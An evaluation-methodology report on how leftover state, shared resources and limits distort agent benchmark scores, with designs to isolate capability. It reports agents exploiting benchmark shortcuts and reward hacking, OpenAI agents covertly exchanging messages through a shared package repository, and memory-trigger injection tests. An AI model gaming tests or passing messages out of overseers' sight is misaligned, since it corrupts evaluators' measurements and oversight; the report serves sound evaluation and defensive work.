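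*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited AutoLab and 14 other agent benchmarks. For each AutoLab task, the audit covered the instructions, how the environment was built, the files an agent could see, the submission, the scoring and, where available, the record of the agent's actions. The method first picks out suspicious events. For each one, an AI judge then decides whether the test made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether the resulting work earned credit. The judge may call a score misleading only if the records support a yes to all three.

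| Where the shortcut came from | AutoLab tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Published answers | 4 | The best known solution is public |
| Hidden state | 8 | The agent can read the answers to a held-out test |
| Predictable task generation | 1 | The structure of the data reveals the solution |
| Evaluation pipeline | 11 | All timed trials use the same input |
| No shortcut found | 12 | |

Shortcuts existed in 24 of the 36 tasks, and 19 of those 24 involved hidden state or faults in the evaluation pipeline. Shao and colleagues describe the 24 tasks in their abstract as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking", but the count covers only exposure. In one task, the agent submitted a published sorting network instead of searching for one, and got full marks. In another, the expected results of a database operation were in a folder the agent could read, but it wrote a genuine solution anyway. The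 share of inflated scores may therefore be much lower than 24 out of 36. One of the pipeline faults could also force a score of zero whatever the agent did.

In the AutoLab faults that Shao and colleagues describe, the benchmark's own build process, not other agents, put the answers in the agent's folders, so a reset between runs would put them back. Testers have to remove such answers from the original environment and keep them where only the scorer can read them.

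The timing faults are closer to state being carried over between runs. AutoLab's sorting task times five trials on the same 50 million numbers, so a program could save its result from the first trial and return it in the other four. The agent in the audit did not do this, but in a probe the auditors built on another benchmark, an agent saved its results during a warm-up phase. The timed phase then measured how long it took to look up the saved results, about 0.009 milliseconds, instead of how long the algorithm took to run.

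A similar task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, asks for a program that can win at CoreWars, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer. The game let each program keep some memory across 100 rounds against the same opponent. The agent wrote a program that tried two strategies in the early rounds and then stuck with the better one. The agent earned credit for a program that learned about a fixed opponent, but the task was meant to test the design of one strong program.

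### Why the same thing can happen in cyber tests

None of these cases involves hacking, and their rates cannot be applied to cyber tests. The same mechanism can still occur there, because it only requires an earlier run to leave behind something useful that a later run can read.

Cyber agents are especially likely to find state left by earlier runs, because intrusions routinely involve searching a machine for passwords and reusing them. A cyber agent may pick up an earlier run's password by doing its task well, whereas an AutoLab agent has to depart from its task to copy a stored answer. In RAND's tests, one model built on another's progress, which is direct evidence from cybersecurity that leftover state changes results.

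### Where state persists and how to check a reset

| Where state persists | What a reset must restore | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The whole file system, including temporary folders, logs and shared drives | Compare a digital fingerprint of every file with the original |
| The target | Its disk, database, settings and running programs | Compare it with a saved snapshot, and run a known solution on a spare copy |
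| Caches | The same contents for every run, whether empty or filled | Inspect the contents and time a fixed operation before each run |
| Accounts and credentials | The original accounts, with new passwords, keys and flags | Try the previous run's credentials, which should all fail |
| The agent's saved memory | An empty store, or the same starting notes for every run | Search the store for text from the previous run |

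A target changed by an earlier run can raise or lower later scores. An agent may leave an administrator account that makes the next run easy, or crash a service and make the next run impossible. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that an agent can also repair a flaw by accident. Checking that the server responds would miss this, so testers need to confirm that the intended attack still works. They should do so on a spare copy of the target, since the attack may change it too.

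Caches are easy to overlook because they often sit outside the sandbox, where several runs can use them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a shared package repository to exchange messages. A cache can also affect results without passing on answers. For example, it can let later runs download their tools faster, which leaves them more of their time limit for the task.

Resetting files does not invalidate a password that an earlier agent learned. If a copy survives anywhere, the password remains usable until the tester changes it. The same applies to flags, so each run should have a new one.

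Saved memory can change a run even if it holds no answers. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 104 tasks in which an agent starts with a harmful rule in its memory and an ordinary-looking request contains a phrase that triggers the rule. A note left by an earlier run could redirect a later agent in the same way.

The checks should run from outside the agent's environment, because an agent that has gained administrator control could alter the list of files or accounts that the tester sees. Testers should also keep the results of failed checks, which identify the runs that may have had help.

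### Ten runs on a server that nobody resets

Consider again an agent that solves a task in 10% of fresh runs, on a server where every run after the first success can read the answer. Run i passes if any of the first i runs found the answer unaided:

P(run i passes) = 1 − 0.9ⁱ

This chance rises from 10% in the first run to 41% in the fifth and 65% in the tenth. The expected average success rate over all ten is

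1 − (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰)/10 = 41%

The agent's chance of succeeding unaided in a single run is still 10%, and its chance of at least one success in ten runs (pass@10) is 65%, the same as on a clean server.

That figure is reliable only if testers count it directly. If they instead put the inflated average of 41% into the usual formula for independent attempts, they get a pass@10 of 99.5%.

The ten-run average also varies much more, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, compared with about 9 on a clean server. There is a 35% chance that no run finds the answer and the score is zero, and a 10% chance that the first run finds it and the score is 100%. Testers who treat the runs as independent will report far too narrow a margin of error.

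Pass@10 rises as well if partial progress carries over. Suppose the task has two steps, getting into a machine and then taking control of it, and a fresh agent has a chance a of about 32% at each. Its chance of completing both is still 10%. Now let any run that gets in leave the way open, so that later runs need only the second step. All ten runs fail in two situations:

- No run gets in, which has probability (1 − a)¹⁰.
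- One of the ten runs is the first to get in, but neither it nor any later run takes control. This has probability 10a(1 − a)¹⁰.

Together these come to about 9%, so pass@10 is 91%.

| What carries over | Expected average over ten runs | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 65% |
| The answer, after the first success | 41% | 65% |
| The answer and the first step | 59% | 91% |
| Damage: each run has a 10% chance of breaking the target for all later runs | 6.5% | 46% |

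The last row assumes that no answer or progress survives between runs. A tester who sees only a final score of 41% cannot tell whether it comes from a capable agent on a clean server or a weak agent on a server that kept state from earlier runs. Seeing the results in run order would help, since a success rate that climbs from run to run is a warning sign of leftover state. Randomizing the order and planting markers can give stronger evidence.

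### Two isolation practices

AgentCanary tests whether agents resist attacks hidden in emails, web pages, tools and saved memory. It runs each evaluation in a temporary container and resets the environment afterwards. A program reads a written specification and builds the emails, files, accounts and memory that the task needs, so the starting state is explicit and easy to rebuild.

AgentCanary lets state persist between sessions within a task because some attacks plant an instruction in one session and trigger it in a later one. Clearing memory between sessions would make those attacks impossible to test. Other tasks have no access to that state.

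A container reset covers only what is inside the container, although Li and colleagues present this isolation as a guarantee. If several runs used one mail server on another machine, that server would need its own reset. AgentCanary's system records could help check for such gaps because they list the files each run changed and the network connections it made. A tester could confirm that every changed file is back to its original state and look for connections to anything the reset does not cover.

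*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tests whether software agents remember what they need from earlier sessions on the same project. A typical task gives the agent an exact marker to use in future code, then omits the marker from the instructions for the third session. Hidden tests check whether the code contains it.

After an adversarial audit of the setup, Singh reran the experiment in containers. The agents' file systems excluded the hidden tests, reference solutions and records of the task sequences. Each combination of model, random seed, test condition, run and project also had its own memory store. Singh says that the files were isolated but the agents' network was not.

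The open network matters less here than in many benchmarks because the decisive markers are random strings, which an agent can't look up in a public walkthrough. But an agent could still retrieve a marker from any reachable service where another run had stored it. One of the memory systems in the study runs on an outside company's servers, so deleting the container would not clear it. Keeping runs separate in that system depends on giving each run its own store.

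AgentCanary's design is a better model for routine cyber tests because it rebuilds more of the environment. For describing isolation, Singh's statement is the better example, since it lets readers see how runs can still affect each other.

### Why a shared store is a form of contamination

Contamination usually means that a model saw the test questions or answers in its training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, divide it into five types according to which remedy fails against each. In the first four, the model learns something in training, which may be the test item, the source material behind the item, a later event that revealed the answer, or a familiar pattern that many items share. In the fifth type, which they call "acquired", the agent obtains the answer during the test.

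Acquired contamination has three levels. The answer may already be in the test environment, the agent may find it on the web, or the agent may have to break out of its sandbox to reach it. Angulo and colleagues place a shared store that persists after a run in the first level, because that level depends on what the environment holds, not on whether the agent has internet access.

The usual remedies of using new, private tasks and disconnecting the sandbox from the internet do not stop an agent from reading files left by earlier runs. If one agent solves a task and saves its exploit in a shared folder, and a second agent reads it, the second agent's pass is contaminated even though the model never saw the task in training and neither agent went online.

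A benchmark's developers therefore cannot certify it as free of this problem. In the example, both runs use the same task and model, but only the first is clean. Whoever runs the test has to establish what the model could access in each run.

Contamination is only one kind of carry-over. Angulo and colleagues limit the term to information about the answer and treat attempts to fool the scorer as a separate problem. If an earlier agent crashed the target, the next result changes even though no answer leaked, so a tester who checks only for leaked answers would miss the change.

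The category is also harder to apply than it looks. When two outside coders used the taxonomy on published evaluation reports, they often disagreed about acquired contamination, and ten of their 18 remaining disagreements were about whether it could apply. One coder marked it not applicable to several agent tests in which the agent clearly had access to a code repository or similar resource. Evaluators could make the same mistake about their own tests and never check a store because they don't think of it as a channel for contamination.

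### When testers should keep the memory

Testers sometimes want to measure learning across runs. A real attacker keeps notes and passwords from one attempt to the next, and companies may deploy agents that remember earlier work. Wiping everything after each run would understate what such an agent can do over a week, and in DreamBench-SWE it would remove the very ability being tested. In Singh's follow-up study, agents without memory passed 21 of 180 final sessions (12%), while agents with memory passed 82 to 97 (46 to 54%), depending on which of three memory systems they used.

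The higher figures are valid as a measure of how often an agent succeeds in a third session when it can use what it saved from the first two. Reporting them as the success rate of an agent without memory would overstate that rate by a factor of about four. Any report of the higher figures should state how many earlier sessions the agent had and what it could keep from them. The reported budget should include the time and tokens spent in those sessions, because the result depends on that work.

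If ten runs share a memory, the unit of analysis is the whole sequence, because the runs are not independent. To estimate how reliably an agent learns, testers need many sequences, each starting with a fresh memory. They also need a comparison group that attempts the same final tasks without memory, because agents can sometimes pass without it. In Singh's 21 passes without memory, the agents had only their instructions and the code left by earlier sessions.

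Testers should also decide whether they want to measure recall or learning. In an early version of DreamBench-SWE, 18 of the 22 tasks depended on a fact that appeared word for word in an earlier session. The agent still had to write working code, but a memory that stored exact text suited those tasks well. A cyber agent that reuses a saved exploit on the same target has shown only that it can recall and apply that exploit. To test whether it has learned a technique, testers would have to let it practise on some targets and then measure it on new ones whose flags and passwords are not in its memory.

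## Terminal-Bench: how computing resources change scores

Runs can affect each other even if testers erase everything that earlier runs left behind. When several runs share a machine, they compete for memory, processor time and network capacity, and a run that gets too little may crash or time out. The clearest measurement of how computing resources change a score comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that the tasks span 16 categories, only one of which is security. The effect sizes therefore do not transfer directly to cyber tests.

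### Anthropic's six resource settings

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment that began when the company's Terminal-Bench scores did not match the official leaderboard. Infrastructure errors were causing as many as 6% of tasks to fail, and most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task.

The cause was how Anthropic enforced each task's memory and processor recommendations. Container software uses two settings, a guaranteed allocation and a hard limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's provider tolerated such spikes.

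Anthropic then ran the same tasks at six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no limit. It used the same harness and Claude model throughout, but does not specify which Claude model.

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

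Increasing resources from 1x to about 3x mainly prevented crashes. Anthropic observed that most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. The averages aren't enough to confirm this, because errors fell by 3.7 points while the score rose by about 2. If that rise was real, around half of the runs that no longer crashed may have passed.

Above 3x, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every run saved from an error had passed, that would explain less than half of the gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to solutions that only work with plenty of resources. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large set of Python packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory,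 so a tight limit favors models whose first approach uses few resources.

Anthropic expects the turning point, 3x on Terminal-Bench, to differ on other benchmarks. On 227 problems from the coding test SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction for Anthropic's other models, but Anthropic has not rigorously tested other developers' models. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) tested several developers' models on Terminal-Bench and found that removing the memory and time limits raised success rates by roughly 5 to 10%. They removed both limits together, so their result doesn't show how much each one mattered.

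Six points is a large effect, but random variation between runs can be just as large. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that a score from a single run per task on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. Averaging over more runs would reduce that variation, but not the effect of a memory limit.

### How simultaneous runs slow each other down

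When testers start several runs on one machine, each in its own container, the containers share the same processor cores. If more programs are ready to run than there are cores, the operating system gives each program short turns, so a command that takes one minute on an idle machine may take two or three. Downloads also slow down when runs share a network connection. Neither delay produces an error message, so the transcript may look normal.

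Memory shortages are more abrupt. When the whole machine runs out, the operating system kills a process to free memory, and that process may belong to a different run from the one that caused the shortage.

The model usually runs on another company's servers or on a separate cluster. After each command, the harness sends the output there and waits for a reply. If the servers are busy, the reply takes longer, and if the request fails, the harness must resend it. A wall-clock limit counts this waiting. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because replies were slower at busy times, but it has not measured the effect.

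In this invented example, an agent attempts a task twice, with a limit of 60 minutes each time. Each attempt needs 60 replies from the model and would run the same commands.

| | Idle machine | Busy machine |
|---|---|---|
| Model replies | 20 min (20 s each) | 30 min (30 s each) |
| Commands | 25 min | 50 min |
| Downloads | 5 min | 10 min |
| Total time needed | 50 min | 90 min |
| Result at 60 minutes | Pass | Timeout |

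If the delays are spread evenly, the agent on the busy machine is two thirds of the way through when its 60 minutes run out. It would have reached that point in 33 minutes on the idle machine, so the delays had the same effect as cutting the time limit to 33 minutes. The agent has also used only two thirds of the tokens it needed, and a limit on tokens alone would have let it finish.

Load can also interfere with an attack directly. In CVE-Bench's timed database attacks, a capable agent can mistake ordinary delays on a busy server for the pauses it is trying to cause, and so extract the wrong data.

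To prevent needless crashes, Anthropic recommends setting the hard limit well above the guaranteed allocation, for example at 3x for Terminal-Bench. This can create a new dependence between runs that share a machine. A machine with 64 GB can fit sixteen runs with 4 GB guaranteed to each. If each may use up to 12 GB, their combined demand could reach 192 GB, and whether one run gets its 12 GB depends on how much the others are using. Running five at a time would avoid this, but the test would take about three times as long. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) goes further by measuring on a dedicated machine with no other load.

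### Missing packages and small token budgets in cyber tests

Cyber tests can also understate capability when the sandbox lacks ordinary tools. In *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, the research group Transluce used its transcript-analysis software on runs from InterCode, a benchmark that includes capture-the-flag challenges. Agents were trying to use packages missing from the sandbox, and installing them raised GPT-4o's solve rate from 68.6% to 78%.

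Kirgis and colleagues give this gain as 10%, which is approximately right only in percentage points. The score rose by 9.4 points, or about 14% of the original score. About 30% of GPT-4o's failures disappeared without any change to the model. The version of *InterCode* in Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests, includes extra packages that agents commonly need, so its scores are not directly comparable with scores from the original sandbox.

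Token budgets can have a larger effect. For the simulated company attack "The Last Ones", AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview, which was still making progress as it approached the limit. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model tested finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, every model would therefore have had a completion rate of zero, although the number of steps completed would still have differed between models. There is also less evidence at high budgets for some older models, which AISI ran 15 times with up to 10 million tokens but only five times with up to 100 million.

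Among shorter cyber tasks, the token budget matters mainly for the hardest ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so going from 25 to 50 million tokens gains about as much as going from 1 to 2 million but requires 25 times as many additional tokens.

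A small token budget can also make progress look slower, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the best recent models, the time horizon is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models from the past year, the upward trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

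The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. When AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in its suite took 12 hours, so the higher estimate probably extends beyond any task the models attempted. AISI also warned that success rates without the cap of 2.5 million were too high to calculate time horizons. It kept the cap so that it could compare models over time, and acknowledged that this understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

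### Faults and different tests

Installing a missing package and raising a token cap can both increase a score, but only the first corrects a fault, which is a condition that the testers did not intend to be part of the task. If they promise an hour on four processor cores and the agent gets half of that, the result is wrong for the stated test, and repairing the machine corrects it. A larger budget changes the stated test, so if a model fails with 2.5 million tokens and passes with 50 million, both results are correct.

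The same limit can be a fault or a legitimate restriction, depending on what testers claim to measure. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a tight token budget undermines a test of an agent's general ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the test claims only to measure one model with one harness and one budget, the score is accurate but may not predict how the model performs with a larger budget. InterCode's missing packages were a fault in any test of hacking skill, because a real attacker can install ordinary software, but they would be a legitimate restriction in a test of what an agent can do on a machine with almost no tools.

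Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, use a simple rule to find faulty resource limits. They run the known correct solution and the scorer, measure the resources these need, and provide at least 1.5 times as much. If a correct solution barely fits within the limit, the limit is too tight. The 1.5x figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 3x, which is a multiple of the recommended amount, not the measured need. The rule requires a known solution, which most ExploitGym tasks lack.

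A crash is harder to classify, because the agent may have caused it. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up programs, excludes runs interrupted by an outside service failure but still scores runs in which the agent used too much memory. Gupta and colleagues count every failure against the agent, including infrastructure failures, because dropping runs can inflate a score. McFadyen and colleagues reran any attempt in which a single model reply took longer than 90 minutes. Rerunning seems best when the servers caused the delay, though it favours models that tend to reason for a very long time. On a shared machine, testers also need a record of the whole machine's memory use to tell whether an agent exceeded its own allowance or something else used up the machine's memory.

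### Which limit to fix

Testers can limit time, tokens, money or the number of actions, and each choice favours different agents.

| Limit | Agents it favours | What can change the result without any change in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Fast models and harnesses with little waiting | Hardware, other runs and server load |
| Tokens | Models that reason briefly | Little, though models divide text into tokens differently |
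| Money | Models with low prices | Price changes and discounts |
| Actions | Agents that do a lot with each command | How the harness counts an action |

Time limits have a large effect on Terminal-Bench scores. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of its tasks and released the result as version 2.1. More than half of the failed runs on this version ended because time ran out, though the share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex had mostly made the models faster, but a reader who saw only the standard results could easily have concluded that it let them solve more tasks.

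*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) notes that the Terminal-Bench scorer checks the machine even after a timeout, so an agent that runs out of time still passes if its work was already complete. Capture-the-flag tests are often stricter, because an agent that has broken in may still need time to find and submit the flag. In ExploitGym, slow servers can also use up part of the two-hour limit.

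A spending limit is close to what matters to many attackers. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI describes a measure proposed by Irregular called cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $50. This figure should fall as the budget grows from a very low level, then rise once most of the extra spending goes to runs that have little chance of succeeding. AISI suggests setting the budget near the lowest point. This works well for finding the cheapest attack, but it can miss successes that a well-funded attacker would pay for, because the success rate may still be rising after the cost per success starts to rise. Prices also change. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of agents that operate a computer, warns that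 its times and costs reflect conditions on the day, since the companies that serve the models control both speed and price.

Limits on actions avoid these problems but count a short command and a long script equally. They also affect attack and defence differently. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), attack success kept rising with spending, while the strongest models nearly reached their best defensive results within about 20 tool calls. DeepSeek V4 Flash made more than 100 calls and levelled off at a lower score. A cap of 20 actions would barely lower the strongest defenders' scores but would stop DeepSeek V4 Flash well short of its best result.

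A token limit is usually the best choice for measuring a single agent's cyber capability, because a busy machine or a slow server does not use it up. Testers still need a time limit, set high enough that few runs reach it. A token limit covers what the model reads and writes but not the work its commands do, so an agent could start a password search that runs for days and use almost no tokens. On tasks like that, processor time is part of the budget, and two agents have the same budget only if they get the same amount of it.

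## Test designs that isolate one agent's capability

Even with a token limit on each run, an agent's score can reflect help from other runs as well as its own work. Testers can separate the two by deciding in advance which agents get help and comparing their scores with those of agents that get none.

### Three arms on the same tasks

The design randomly assigns attempts to three groups, or arms, which all face the same tasks. The pass rates in this table are invented.

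| Arm | Set-up | Token budget per attempt | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | One agent on a fresh copy of the task | 50 million | 30% |
| Isolated with notes | The same, plus a fixed packet of notes from earlier runs | 50 million | 45% |
| Declared team | Five agents that may exchange messages | 50 million in total | 50% |

The isolated arm estimates individual capability, here at 30%. The notes add 15 percentage points. The team scores 20 points higher than the lone agent for the same spending.

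Part of the team's gain may come from having five tries instead of one. Suppose 12% of the isolated runs had passed within their first 10 million tokens, one team member's share. If all the tasks are equally hard, five agents working separately with 10 million tokens each would produce at least one pass 1 − 0.88⁵ = 47% of the time. Cooperation would then explain only about three of the 20 points. This estimate assumes that agents start work the same way whatever their token budget.

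Testers have to freeze the packet of notes before the experiment starts. Otherwise, runs could add to it, and later runs would get more help than earlier ones. The tasks also need new flags and passwords, as with any reset. Notes that contain a finished exploit test whether an agent can reuse it, while notes on dead ends and half-finished leads test whether it can build on earlier work. A single packet may be unusually good or bad, so it is safer to prepare several from different earlier runs and assign them at random.

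Both comparisons need tasks that isolated agents sometimes fail. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) added a memory of earlier findings to agents that do penetration testing, which means breaking into a system to find its weaknesses. Their newer system solved all three test machines in every trial without the memory, so the memory could not raise its success rate. The memory was meant to stop agents from repeating earlier searches, but the agents never repeated searches on these machines. On one machine, agents with the memory needed 30% fewer decisions on average, but the researchers discounted this because there was no repeated work to avoid.

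Even a well-run three-arm test doesn't show why a team outperforms five separate agents. The team may do better because it divides the work or because its members catch each other's mistakes, and testers would need further arms to tell which. The result applies only to the team size and method of communication tested. The test also doesn't show whether agents would cooperate without permission, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

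### Control tasks

Some runs should have a known correct result. Testers can mix in scripted runs that replay a reference solution on the same servers, with the same limits and scorer as the agents' runs. These should all pass. If five out of 100 fail, the test is rejecting about 5% of correct solutions, and the records show which servers caused the failures. Unlike a reset check before a run, a scripted run goes through the whole test under the same load as the agents.

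A script usually finishes in minutes, so it would miss faults that appear late in a run. On the Anthropic task whose target shut down after 24 hours, for example, it would have succeeded before the shutdown. Some scripted runs should wait until near the time limit before they attack. This control also works only on tasks with a known solution.

For the opposite control, testers repair the flaw in a solvable task and leave everything else unchanged. Any pass is then a false success unless the agent used a second flaw that nobody knew about. Real software may contain one, so testers still have to read the transcript of any pass. If none of 60 such runs passes, testers can be 95% confident that the rate of false success on these tasks is below about 5%.

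OpenAI's July runs suggest that stuck agents are more likely to look for shortcuts, so the rate on repaired tasks probably overstates the rate on the rest of the test.

When a control task exposes a shortcut, testers should close it and rerun the solvable version of the task. Shao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the "Mislead gap":

G = S(with the shortcut) − S(without it)

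In their paired comparisons, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, where 1.00 means the shortcut raised the score from zero to full marks. Every pair involved a shortcut the auditors had already found, so the typical gap across a benchmark is probably much smaller.

### Separate servers in random order

The isolated arm measures one agent's capability only if the isolation holds. Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish inner protections, which depend on the model's trained restraint, from outer protections, which are built into the test environment. They argue that current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections. The isolated arm needs outer protections, such as hardware-enforced separation and an agent account without permission to read the answers.

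Abdelnabi and colleagues also suggest instructing an agent to cheat and giving it a budget of, say, $10,000. If it can't compromise the environment for that amount, testers treat the environment as effectively secure. For a three-arm test, the cheating agents should also try to pass a message from one run to another. If they fail, a channel could still exist, but agents with a much smaller budget and a different task would be less likely to find it.

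Separate servers can still differ in speed, software versions or network quality. If every team ran on the newest machines, the team arm would look better than it is. Assigning attempts to servers at random stops such differences from consistently favouring one arm. With few servers, it is better to run the same number of attempts from every arm on each server, with a full reset between attempts, and randomise only the order.

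Randomizing the order of runs prevents two further errors. Model providers may be slower at certain times of day, and anything that survives a reset helps or harms later runs more than earlier ones. If testers ran all the isolated agents first and all the teams last, both would look like effects of teamwork.

Random order also lets testers check for carry-over. They measure how steeply the pass rate rises or falls over the sequence, then shuffle the results thousands of times. If only 1% of the shuffled sequences have a trend at least as steep as the real one, the real trend is unlikely to be due to chance.

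### Markers that reveal leakage

Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend canary tokens, random strings hidden in places that an agent has no legitimate reason to visit. An agent that reproduces one has reached a forbidden part of the environment, so its score is unreliable.

A variation on this idea can detect leakage between runs. Each run gets its own marker, placed where the agent will probably copy it during ordinary work, such as in a server's name or a comment in the source code. If the marker from run 17 turns up in run 43, information has leaked from one to the other. A marker hidden in a forbidden folder would not reveal this, because an agent can share its notes without opening that folder.

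The markers should be meaningless strings that give no access to anything. Testers search for them in transcripts, submissions, caches and shared stores. Like the reset checks, the search should run outside the agents' environment. Testers can check the search by having a scripted run leave a marker in a shared store and confirming that the search finds it.

Finding one run's marker in another run is strong evidence of leakage, but not finding one is weaker evidence of isolation, because an agent may pass on an idea in its own words or notice the marker and remove it. Markers also don't reveal interference that carries no information, such as one run slowing another down.

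### Forty runs on one server

If testers cannot give each run its own server, they have to allow for runs on the same server having similar results. Survey statisticians use a correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per server, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs on the same server. When ρ is 0, runs on the same server are no more alike than runs on different servers, and when it is 1, all runs on a server have the same result. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would carry the same information.

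With 1,200 runs, 40 per server, and a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between outcomes on the same server, the design effect is 4.9, so the runs give as much information as about 245 independent ones. If the pass rate is 30%, the 95% margin of error is 5.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 if all 1,200 runs were independent.

| Servers | Runs per server | Total runs | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
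|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 1,200 | 4.9 | 245 |
| 30 | 80 | 2,400 | 8.9 | 270 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 2.9 | 414 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 | 1.0 | 1,200 |

Spreading the original 1,200 runs over 60 servers instead of 30 adds the equivalent of 169 independent runs without using more tokens, while doubling the number of runs on the same 30 servers adds only 25.

Testers estimate ρ from how much the average result varies between servers beyond what chance would produce, so they need more than one server. The roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board shared one repository, so testers can't calculate how much the agents' results would vary if the experiment were repeated.

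Results from repeated runs of the same task are also correlated, because some tasks are harder than others. AISI accounts for this in its time-horizon estimates by resampling tasks and runs 1,000 times and reporting the spread. Tests with shared servers would need to resample the servers too. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise enough. Such a tool would stop too early if it treated 40 related runs as independent.

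The design effect corrects the margin of error but doesn't change the score. The agent in the earlier example solves a task in 10% of fresh runs, but because the server keeps every answer, its expected average over ten runs per server is 41%. With 30 such servers, the correct 95% margin is about 14 points, so testers would typically report a range of 27 to 55%, well above the true figure of 10%.

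Methods for removing this kind of bias come from research on interference, including vaccine trials, where vaccinating one person can protect the neighbours. Researchers often assume that people affect only others in their own village, a condition called partial interference, which lets them randomise whole villages. Testers can similarly assign each server to a single model or arm, so that anything one model leaves behind can't help another.

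Randomising whole servers makes the comparison between models cleaner, but it still measures agents that may be helping each other. To estimate individual capability, testers can also randomly vary the number of runs per server. In the example, servers with one run would average 10%, those with five runs 26% and those with 20 runs 60%. The single-run average estimates what an unaided agent can do, and the rise from 10% to 60% measures the interference. Both designs require the servers to be separate from each other. If they share a package repository, runs on one server can affect runs on another, and the whole experiment is effectively a single cluster.

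### Ten runs of "The Last Ones"

Most cyber ranges have the opposite problem of too few runs. Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step range The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, while a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in the model's development) finished it in six of ten.

The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible success rates for results like these. For an observed rate p in n independent runs, it is

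(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples. After 12 passes in 12 runs, it gives a range of exactly 100% to 100%.

| Range | Model | Finished | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
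| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The jump from three to six is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview is stronger. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 37% of the time. The evidence is better when combined with the result from Cooling Tower, a range based on industrial control systems, which the first version never finished. Testers would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token range run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus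 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, the 84 runs would cost about $7,100.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two finishes in ten runs for GPT-5.5, while AISI's later post reports three. One more finish is enough to move the interval from 6–51% to 11–60%.

The intervals also assume independent runs. If all ten Mythos Preview runs shared a server and ρ were 0.1, they would be equivalent to 5.3 independent runs, and the interval for three finishes would widen to about 7–69%.

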